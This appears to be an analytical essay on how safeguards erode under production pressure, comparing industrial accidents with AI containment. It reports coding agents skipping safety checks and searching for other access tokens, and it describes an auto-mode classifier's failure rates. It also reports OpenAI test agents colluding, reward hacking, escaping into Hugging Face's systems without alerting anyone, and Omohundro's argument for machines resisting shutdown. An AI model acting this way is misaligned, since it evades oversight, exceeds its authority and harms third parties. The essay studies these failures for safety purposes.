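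People also commented on a smaller share of the pull requests they still reviewed. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Changes that did get a commented review took longer. Before the surge, 90% of them were finished within about 63 hours. That rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered because more of the work skipped commented review.

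The order to double output was probably not enough to cause this. Output barely rose when the order came, and the gain followed each developer's own use of AI. The immediate problem for reviewers was the volume of code, whatever its cause. But the target was measured in merged changes, so an hour a reviewer spent finding a subtle fault added nothing to it. Late in the study, the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The company had authorized this bypass, so it was closer to NASA's waivers than to defeating a door switch with a spare actuator.

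So far the records show no damage. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers who merged AI-written code were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human comments had been stopping many serious faults, reverts would probably have risen when the share of reviews with comments nearly halved. Perhaps the comments rarely caught such faults, or the automated reviewers caught them too.

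However, people revert a change only after they notice a problem, and they notice some problems late. He and his colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out other harms. Reviewing also teaches people how their colleagues' code works, and a company could go without that knowledge for years before needing it. The result also comes from a single company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its gains are probably larger than most others would see.

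Evidence from open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes through pull requests, is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 77.8 per cent of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people using AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got theirs through faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did.

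Data from 224 organizations with AI projects, reported in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), suggest that whether code gets reviewed depends heavily on who submits it. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed that gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate for pull requests from people who run fleets of agents fell below 30 per cent. But it was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so their work was already getting less review than other people's.

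### Asking less and confining more

If people click through prompts because there are too many, the makers of coding agents can show fewer prompts and limit what the agent can do. A sandbox confines the agent to an area from which it cannot reach the rest of the computer or the internet, so most commands need no approval because they can't damage anything outside. Anthropic considers its sandbox safe but troublesome, because users must configure each new ability and any task that needs the internet breaks the isolation. Users therefore have a reason to stop using the sandbox, just as machinists have a reason to bypass a guard that hides the cutter. The company's article gives no figures for how much harm the sandbox prevents.

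Auto mode keeps the internet connection and sorts actions by how much harm they could do. The agent may read and search files freely. It may also edit files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those changes. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether the user has authorized them. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

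The full system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Usually the classifier detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the system is a big improvement for people who had turned the prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who had been checking every action carefully.

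In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 dangerous commands (89 per cent) and missed 116. The testers caught only six of those 116, so showing people the prompts as well would have raised the total blocked to 943. The two barriers tended to fail together, because testers catching their usual 13.6 per cent would have stopped about 16 of the commands that auto mode missed.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and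 also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. A stronger test would randomly assign real users to a mode and measure the resulting harm.

Unlike the machines in earlier sections, coding agents sometimes look for a way around a barrier themselves. Anthropic describes an agent that failed a safety check before releasing some software, then tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another got a login error and, without asking, began searching the computer's settings for other access tokens, which might have been meant for a different task. A user who turns off the prompts may therefore be removing a barrier that the agent is already trying to get past.

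When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent an instruction to find a safer method and not to evade the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. People may take rare prompts more seriously than frequent ones, but even early in their sessions, the testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands.

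## Do AI developers relax their own containment?

AI companies put barriers around models they are still training and testing, and they work under strong pressure to release those models soon. Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this makes them prone to the same gradual drift as NASA. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its account of how its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The decisions OpenAI's staff made in the weeks before that breach are some of the best evidence so far on whether the argument is right.

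### Four mechanisms from earlier disasters

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from research on organizational failure:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people urging caution have to prove their case.
- False assurance from success leads people to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term, keeps warnings from people who could act on them.
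- Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to trust and cooperate with the companies they regulate.

Their main example of eroded oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. Boeing had widened the software's authority during development and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was supposed to check Boeing's work, and FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns.

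The paper claims that AI companies show all four mechanisms at once, but its evidence is uneven. To support its claim that the companies already put the burden of proof on whoever urges caution, it cites mostly theoretical and policy writing about AI races, including a 2014 book. Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no conclusive evidence and that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers quitting in protest and companies repeatedly revising their safety policies would be consistent with both normalization of deviance and learning under difficult conditions.

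The comparison with older disasters has limits too. An engineer can measure how far hot gas has eaten into an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign or normal. AI developers also know far more about this kind of risk than NASA or Boeing did. They employ substantial safety teams, and some publicly warn about the technology they sell. The paper argues that awareness does not help unless the organization's structure changes, but it concedes that this is hard to verify.

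### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI's tests measured how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff ran the tests in an isolated environment with some safeguards off, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do. This bypass was authorized, but the agents then found the way out on their own. They were pursuing a goal, so they were likely to find any gap the staff had left open.

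| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | The leaders who handled the July emergency still did not know about the messages |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A failed internal service, with signs that someone had taken control of it | Staff took the service offline, closed the gaps they knew of and resumed testing on 7 July |
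| 19 July | Another security alert | Staff investigated, stopped the tests and, on 20 July, connected them to Hugging Face |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI realized that its agents were probably the intruders, and it said so publicly the next day.

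OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on how much the company ought to have noticed. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have".

### Accepted as normal, or never passed on?

The warning in May seems to have failed because it did not reach the leaders responsible for the July response. One team had seen agents cooperating without permission, but the leaders did not know that the messages existed or why they mattered. They treated the events of 5 July as a break-in, closed the route and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages. They might have kept the tests off for longer if they had known that agents had been pooling discoveries since May. This fits structural secrecy well, although it is not clear why the team's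 observation never reached them.

Secrecy explains much less of what happened on 27 June. The responders had already traced the alert to a test and found that agents were exchanging messages. They had enough information to stop the run, but the on-call staff judged that stopping it was unnecessary, possibly because a hacking test is bound to set off some alarms, so an alarm can look like a sign that the test is working. NASA similarly came to see foam strikes as a routine maintenance matter, although its specifications did not allow foam to come off the tank.

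That decision accepted a departure from the company's own standard, which is how normalization begins. But normalization at NASA took years of such decisions, while the sequence at OpenAI lasted about six weeks, with different people handling each step. Staff also reacted strongly on 5 July and took the service offline the same day. The record is too short to show that OpenAI had come to regard escapes as normal, and the June decision may just have been a misjudgement.

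The restart two days later is the clearest example of false assurance. Staff resumed testing after closing the gaps they knew about. That would be a reasonable way to repair a pump, but it is weak protection against agents that look for another gap. These agents found one within about a day.

Barkett and colleagues make the broader claim that each model released without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next one. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, described a somewhat different problem in The Atlantic when he explained why he had resigned. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argues that OpenAI works by trial and error and improves its safeguards after finding problems, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures", and that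 the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. If he is right, OpenAI does learn from its failures, but this approach works only while they stay small enough to survive.

### Pressure to release on time

The accounts of staff warnings and release deadlines come from a New York Times investigation of 29 September 2026, which The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the passage in which the employees say that the company added no security measures afterwards.

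The reporters saw the emails, so the exchange is better documented than most complaints from anonymous staff. The claim that nothing changed depends on the two employees' word. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the investigation, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*.

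Unlike the sighting in May, this warning reached the executives, who replied by citing the schedule. The exchange is the closest parallel in the case to the teleconference before Challenger's launch. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies answer every safety objection in writing, but these employees did get a written answer. The paper's other proposal, a safety team that can halt a release without approval from the managers who want to ship it, would have helped them more.

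The gap they complained about was real. OpenAI used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. Turning off the ordinary safeguards served the purpose of the tests, because those safeguards could hide the models' abilities. A monitor that only reads the reasoning would not have hidden them in the same way, so leaving it out is harder to defend. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it has since improved them specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

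Two things weaken the link between the deadline and the breach. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release deadline can't have applied to it directly, though the tests also covered GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models. Executives at a fast-growing company also probably receive many warnings, and reporters will look for the ones that came true.

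WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. The three allege that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The public evidence doesn't show who is right, but if other employees believe the three, they will be slower to report anything odd they see.

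### Who checks the developers?

Barkett and colleagues think the erosion of oversight is perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms in AI. "Erosion" is not quite the right word, because AI companies never had a regulator like the FAA whose oversight could erode. They write their own safety policies, run the tests those policies call for, and decide whether they have passed.

Fortune (2026) describes a dispute that shows the difficulty of a developer interpreting its own safety policy, even if its reading is correct. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties the safeguards a model needs to the danger of its abilities. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk, and safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not added the required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that these were required only for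 models that could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. That defence would be hard to use for the models that attacked Hugging Face, which reportedly worked by themselves for days.

Outside scrutiny of the breach was also limited. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covers the agents' behaviour at the height of the incident and leaves out the sighting in May, the decision on 27 June and the first response on 5 July. Barkett and colleagues present the NTSB as a model for AI because it investigates independently of both the regulator and the industry. Its investigation of the Tempe crash, for example, examined Uber's decision, months earlier, to remove the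 second operator.

OpenAI also did not disclose a related incident at first, as Collins (2026) reports in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach.

### A security failure or an alignment failure?

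Many security specialists see the breach as ordinary carelessness. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says basic engineering practices could have prevented it entirely. Khlaaf thinks talk of rogue machines suits OpenAI because it shifts the blame and makes the models look powerful. Marcus likewise blames a greedy company and argues that the agents did what their makers programmed them to do.

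There is good evidence for part of this. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises its surroundings during the hacking evaluation. Using ChatGPT's system prompt and software could cut this tendency more than a hundredfold, so OpenAI already had measures that would have greatly reduced the risk.

The agents' recorded reasoning is hard to explain by carelessness alone. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents often recognized that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their assignment, and that most kept going. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Investigators looked at about 1,200 agents and found that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did. A few agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing.

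People who call the incident an alignment failure, meaning that the models pursued something other than what their developers intended, point to the training. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. During one training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe the environment for shortcuts became more common. The tests also gave the agents no good way to stop. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many agents carried on for days after finding the answer because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

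In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree with the security specialists that OpenAI did not protect itself adequately and that known methods would have prevented this breach. But they do not think decades-old security practice is enough. They argue that controlling capable agents is an unsolved problem and that developers will keep up only if they invest in it. They expect an extra dollar spent on control to do more good than one spent on alignment, because control can work even when a model is misaligned.

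Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. This matters for their remedy, because better control methods would not have helped OpenAI if it had left them off, as it did with its monitors. They recognize this and call for standards on how AI companies govern themselves and legal liability for what agents do.

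Each failure made the other more harmful. Well-behaved agents would have stayed inside a leaky test environment, and with better monitoring, staff could have stopped badly behaved ones in time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed both poor security and sloppy training, and added that other AI companies are not much better. The security failure matters more to the question of whether developers relax their containment, because it was the one staff could have changed in June by ending a run.

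### Anthropic's simulated tests on real systems

Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models got out of tests and attacked outside systems. Anthropic described four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026. In each, it had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, so they broke into real systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

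This was a slip. Nobody at Anthropic wanted the connection or gained anything from it, so it was neither a workaround nor normalization of deviance. Still, its effect was worse than that of many deliberate bypasses, because people who switch off a barrier at least know it is off. A simple check before each run, such as trying to reach an outside website from inside the test, would probably have revealed the mistake.

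In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic blamed the models' behaviour as well as the configuration. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. The instruction that everything was simulated had probably made the behaviour worse by giving the models a reason to ignore such evidence.

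Several companies had similar incidents, which suggests that OpenAI's culture is not the whole explanation. Tests of hacking ability are hazardous for anyone who runs them, and the whole industry may have settled on the same weak protection. Barkett and colleagues warn that where no mature standard exists, common practice becomes the standard and nobody recognizes it as deviant.

### Pauses, delays and published investigations

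OpenAI has stopped some profitable work, which would be unlikely if AI companies were drifting steadily towards disaster. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model behind the breach. It also moved staff to security and alignment, and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. Separately, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after the model worked round the company's controls. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although by mid-November the testing firm Artificial Analysis was already ranking that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

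These pauses followed incidents, so they do not refute the theory. NASA also stopped flying after each shuttle disaster and made real reforms, many of which later weakened. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain with the theory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted this. But the company was under fierce public scrutiny by then, so it did face outside pressure. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

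Barkett and colleagues suggest distinguishing learning from normalization by tracking how companies revise their safety policies over several years. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and keep or strengthen the thresholds, whereas if they are normalizing deviance, the rules should loosen after a competitor's release. Nobody has yet tracked these revisions systematically. OpenAI's changes after the breach fit the learning pattern, but they cover a few months when the company was under intense public scrutiny.

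One of those changes addresses the decision of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also plans to specify who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

The rule will be hardest to maintain when false alarms are common. Suppose staff receive 100 severe alerts a month and can't clear 20 of them in time. If one of those 20 is a real escape, the rule also stops 19 harmless runs, some perhaps just before a launch. Researchers will press for faster clearances, and responders may start to clear alerts as readily as users of coding agents approve commands.

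## Is production pressure a substitute for a goal in the machine?

The agents in OpenAI's tests were pursuing a goal and found their own way out. A milling machine has no goal, but the barrier still fails when a worker defeats its door switch with a spare actuator. If pressure on people has much the same effect as a goal in the machine, a machine without goals is much less safe than it looks.

### What a goal adds

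The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the classic argument about goals with a robot that only plays chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) assumes that the robot takes whatever actions will win it the most games. It can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody built in a survival instinct. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to break into other computers. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that the robot could spend money on chess books and tutors, which gives it a motive to rob banks. Almost any aim gives similar reasons, because almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and fewer restrictions. Omohundro calls the resulting tendencies "drives" and says that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

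A barrier does not remove those reasons. Omohundro expects that if programmers deny such a machine access to its own code, it will treat the barrier as something "to work around". If they give it a revulsion against changing its code, it may build a second machine to run the changed version.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky came up with the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy, the tendency of a blocked search to find a similar option. Suppose a program scores its three best options at 100, 99 and 60, and its designers forbid the first. The program then picks the option worth 99, which probably resembles the forbidden one, and loses only one point. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a cycle in which the program behaves well for a while after each ban, then becomes more capable and gains new options, the best of which narrowly avoids the ban. For example, a happiness-maximizing machine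 that may not hand out heroin considers paying other people to do it, and later considers an advertising campaign for the drug. The article therefore recommends letting a machine choose only from approved strategies, instead of from all those that aren't forbidden.

Both arguments have critics. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the options its designers defined, so the program could never pursue that goal by robbing a bank. That is true of a program that can represent only chess moves, but not of an agent that can run commands on a networked computer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article objected instead that a design needing endless patches looks so hopeless that sensible engineers would abandon it. They might, but factories and hospitals can't abandon people, who also look for the next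 best option. For example, a machinist whose spare actuator no longer fits may take off the whole guard.

### Pressure and goals compared

The table sets Omohundro's kind of machine beside people who are under pressure to produce.

| | A goal in a capable machine | Production pressure on people |
|---|---|---|
| What is sought | Whatever serves the goal, including freedom and resources in general | Today's output or an easier shift |
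| Breadth of search | Any option the machine can represent, including ones nobody has thought of | Mostly methods close at hand, though many people are looking |
| Persistence | As long as the machine runs with that goal | Individuals tire or leave, but their successors face the same targets |
| Access to the keys | The machine has to find or steal them | People often hold them already |
| Concealment | Useful whenever people might interfere | Common towards inspectors, less so among colleagues |
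| Speed | Possibly hours or less | Often years, though one shift can be enough |
| When harm shows | Carries on unless the goal counts that harm | People usually stop, if they notice the harm and understand it |

The main arguments for treating production pressure as equivalent to a goal in the machine are that the pressure persists and that the people under it already have access to the safeguards. The demand for output returns every day, and people keep the workarounds that help them meet it and drop the ones that don't. This feedback produces drift. People also seldom have to break in to bypass a safeguard. The Chernobyl crew had authority for most of their bypasses, and a foreman has the key to the cabinet. Omohundro's robot would have to work hard to get around a safeguard that a supervisor can waive by signing a form.

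Omohundro also argues that markets, like evolution, correct only the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now, whereas a self-examining machine would look for every weakness it might have. A rival can undercut a firm this year if the firm spends too long on inspections, but it can't profit from the firm's missing interlock until somebody gets hurt. Competition therefore removes precautions much more reliably than it restores them.

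Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* supplies much of the case against treating production pressure as a substitute for a goal in the machine. It compares companies with a machine far more capable than any person, and finds that people inside a company do not all work toward the same end. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of prosecution. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the legal risk would get only part of the benefit, so even a ruthless company would have trouble finding volunteers. Employees will not do whatever it takes to keep their company alive, and a company thinks no faster than the people in it. Adding people also does not make a search for solutions much cleverer. Garry Kasparov, for example, beat a worldwide team at chess.

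The people in the earlier cases also wanted much less than Omohundro's robot would. A machinist who defeats a door interlock isn't trying to disable the fire alarm or the emergency stop as well. The robot would have a reason to weaken every limit on it, including those that have not yet got in its way.

People also stop when they are frightened. NASA grounded the shuttle after each disaster, and OpenAI's staff took a service offline the day they saw that something had seized control of it. But fear stops people only when they recognize the danger, and the damaged O-rings had frightened only a few engineers.

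### Four barriers and one rushed shift

Production pressure can make it far more likely that every barrier is down at once, even if nobody intends to let the hazard out. Suppose a plant has four barriers, each out of action 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all four are down together 0.1⁴ of the time, or 1 hour in 10,000. Now suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance, in any given hour, that a shift in a hurry has disabled all four to finish a job. All four are then down for 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 of the time, or about 1 hour in 100.

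Nearly all the risk now comes from the shared cause, so the usual improvements hardly matter. Adding a fifth barrier that the same shift can disable leaves the figure at about 1 in 100, and so does halving the time that each barrier is out of action. Putting one of the four barriers where the shift can't reach it helps much more. That barrier still fails 10 per cent of the time, but all four are then down only about 1 hour in 900.

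A rushed shift is in one respect a worse common cause of failure than a random flood, because people tend to rush when the plant is running hard and trouble is more likely.

An accident also requires something dangerous to happen while the barriers are down, and a goal makes a large difference to how soon that happens. Suppose that in a plant without goals a dangerous surge comes by chance once in 1,000 hours, while a machine with a reason to get out tries the barriers every hour. If each hour is independent of the last, the average wait before something gets through is as follows.

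| | Barriers fail independently | With a 1% chance of a rushed shift |
|---|---|---|
| Surge that comes by chance | About 1,100 years | About 11 years |
| Machine that tries every hour | About 14 months | About 4 days |

With these invented figures, pressure shortens the wait about a hundredfold and a goal shortens it a thousandfold. The two effects multiply, which is a good reason not to relax the containment of an AI agent that may be searching for a way out. But if surges are ten times as common on rushed shifts, the wait under pressure alone falls from 11 years to about 14 months, the same as for the searching machine without pressure.

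The machine has a further advantage if it can get past one barrier and wait there for the next to fail. It then needs about 10 hours for each of the four barriers, or 40 hours in all, instead of having to find all four down at once. A hazard without a goal gets some of the same advantage when people leave a bypass in place after the job is done, as they did in most of the German cases, because the gaps accumulate until a surge arrives.

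### Seven batches of uranium at Tokaimura

The objection that people open a gap but do not push the hazard through it holds for most interlocks, but not for the accident in Tokaimura, Japan. A chain reaction started there on 30 September 1999 in JCO's small nuclear fuel preparation plant.

In the approved process, workers dissolved uranium powder in acid, mixed the solution in a narrow column and passed it in controlled amounts to a wider precipitation tank. The column's shape was a barrier because it let enough neutrons escape through the sides to keep *k* below 1, so any chain reaction would die out. The licence also limited the mass of uranium to 2.4 kilograms at the enrichment JCO was using that day.

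According to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999), JCO changed its procedure in November 1996, without permission from the regulators, so that workers could dissolve the powder in steel buckets. In September 1999 the workers went further and poured the solution from the bucket straight into the precipitation tank, which was 45 centimetres across. Skipping the column removed two protections, its safe shape and its part in controlling how much solution went into the tank. The written mass limit remained, but nothing in the equipment enforced it. The workers poured in four batches on 29 September and three more the next morning. The chain reaction began when the tank held about 16 kilograms of uranium, nearly seven times the limit. Two of the three workers later died.

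The workers had an ordinary motive, which was to save time. A witness quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Shortcomings Surface at Nuclear Site* said that using buckets took 30 minutes and the proper procedure took three hours. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999*, the workers had used buckets many times without harm, but with uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent. This batch was enriched to 18.8 per cent, and nobody had taught them how that changed the danger.

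The JCO case has more features of a search than the other cases in which the machine had no goal. The French atomic energy commission, the CEA, describes a series of changes to the procedure, two of which the company's safety group approved and wrote into its manual. Modern Power Systems' *Disaster in Tokai Mura* reports that the company did not send its revised procedures to the regulator, apparently because it knew the regulator would reject them. This was a crude form of concealment to protect a shortcut, and it went on for years.

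The workers also carried the hazard past the barriers, because their job was to move uranium from vessel to vessel. By contrast, a machinist's job is to make parts, and opening a guard doesn't move the cutter. When the product is itself the hazard, as with explosives, pathogens or enriched uranium, pressure to move the product is also pressure to move the hazard.

Tokaimura supports the strong version of the claim better than Chernobyl or the shuttle accidents do, because the equipment JCO had installed would very probably have prevented the accident if the workers had used it. A defender of the weak version could reply that the designers should also have given the precipitation tank a safe shape, so that the shortcut would have done no harm. But they had put a sound safeguard ahead of the tank, unlike the designers of the Chernobyl control rods.

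### When a workaround lets a failure feed itself

The workers at Tokaimura did stop once there were signs of harm. They left the building when the alarms sounded, but the reaction continued on and off for about 20 hours.

Most earlier accidents of this type ended by themselves. The World Nuclear Association compares them to a saucepan of milk boiling over, since the reaction stops once it has thrown the liquid out of the vessel. At Tokaimura, the solution apparently boiled until steam bubbles stopped the reaction, then cooled until the bubbles disappeared and the reaction restarted. In the Chernobyl reactor, steam had the opposite effect and raised the power. The water in the cooling jacket around the Tokaimura tank helped sustain the reaction by reflecting escaping neutrons back into the uranium. The reaction ended after workers made ten trips to the area to drain the jacket, and others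 then added boric acid to keep it from restarting. A self-propagating failure can stay small and still kill people through radiation, as this one did after releasing only about as much energy as two litres of petrol.

A workaround can turn a self-limiting failure into a self-propagating one when it removes the barrier that kept *k* below 1. At Tokaimura, that barrier was the narrow column. A closed fire door serves the same purpose in an office, and propping it open with a chair can let a fire in one room spread across the whole floor. Defeating most guards does not have this effect. A worker who reaches past an open guard may lose a finger, but that injury does not cause injuries at other machines.

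Computer services can fail in the same self-sustaining way. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) collected 22 examples from 11 organizations. They call a failure metastable when it continues after its trigger has gone. Their simplest illustration is a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If its operators add a cache, a store of recent answers that handles 90 per cent of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache then fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

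Retries can then keep the overload going. Suppose a service can handle 300 requests a second and receives 250, and a brief fault creates such a long queue that every request times out before the service answers it. If the senders' software tries each request three times, the load rises to 750 a second, and the service stays overloaded after engineers have repaired the fault. The service is certain to recover without help only if it accepts fewer than 100 new requests a second, a third of its capacity. Few companies would pay for that much idle equipment. Huang and colleagues point out that operators choose to run in the vulnerable state all the time because it is much more efficient.

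Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the study. About 45 per cent of the triggers were engineers' errors or hidden bugs. In over half the cases, engineers had to reduce the load to restore service. The sample comes from public reports of serious outages, so it can't show how often vulnerable systems run for years without trouble. But at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were failures of this kind.

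In these cases, people under pressure to use their equipment fully had brought *k* close to 1, and a small fault was then enough to cause a failure. Nobody was looking for a way past a barrier, and the retrying software had no plan to bring the service down.

### Has the goal only moved?

A critic can accept all this and still say that the claim is too large a concession. If people find the way past the barrier while pursuing their own aims, then getting past containment does take a goal, but the operators have it instead of the machine. On this view, Tokaimura is not an example of a goalless system escaping, because the system included people who wanted to finish early.

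The objection is right about the wording. Anyone who says that a goalless system "found" a way out through its operators has counted the operators as part of the system, and operators have goals. Kenton and colleagues' method of drawing boundaries around an agent leads to the same answer.

But this objection is weaker than it seems, because every plant is built for some purpose. If any human purpose in the background counts as the missing goal, every industrial accident has one, and no accident could disprove the claim. A more useful test is whether someone's aim led them to bypass a particular barrier. That happened at Tokaimura, but not at the Fermi reactor, where a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, or in most of the computer outages.

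A goal in the machine also gives a more lasting reason to get around a safeguard than production pressure does. The workers at Tokaimura would presumably have used the column if it had been as quick as using a bucket, whereas Omohundro's robot would have a reason to defend its escape route. Engineers can often remove the reason for a workaround by redesigning the task, but they can't remove the robot's reason to acquire more computing power without changing its goal.

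The objection matters to anyone who hopes to make AI systems safe by building them without goals. Bengio and colleagues concede that a user can turn their non-agentic system into part of an agent by carrying out its answers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is an agent that determines its own future, and expect control to stay mainly with people and organizations. If they are right, the aims that matter most for containment belong to those people and organizations, and building AI without goals does not change those aims.

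### Is the organization the agent?

Calling the goal human doesn't settle whose goal it is. No single person at NASA wanted to fly with burnt seals, and the company that ran the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise did not want it to sail with its doors open. According to *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency* (2016), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some organizations, including companies, governments and universities, are agents in their own right.

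According to *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019), an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. A company can meet these conditions through its records, targets and chain of command, but a crowd of pedestrians can't. Neither can two people carrying a sofa downstairs, since they share a plan without forming a third agent. Kuipers (2012) goes further and says that corporations are artificial intelligent agents that already exist.

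Others think such language is only shorthand. List quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. List answers that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, which gives us some reason to think they are agents.

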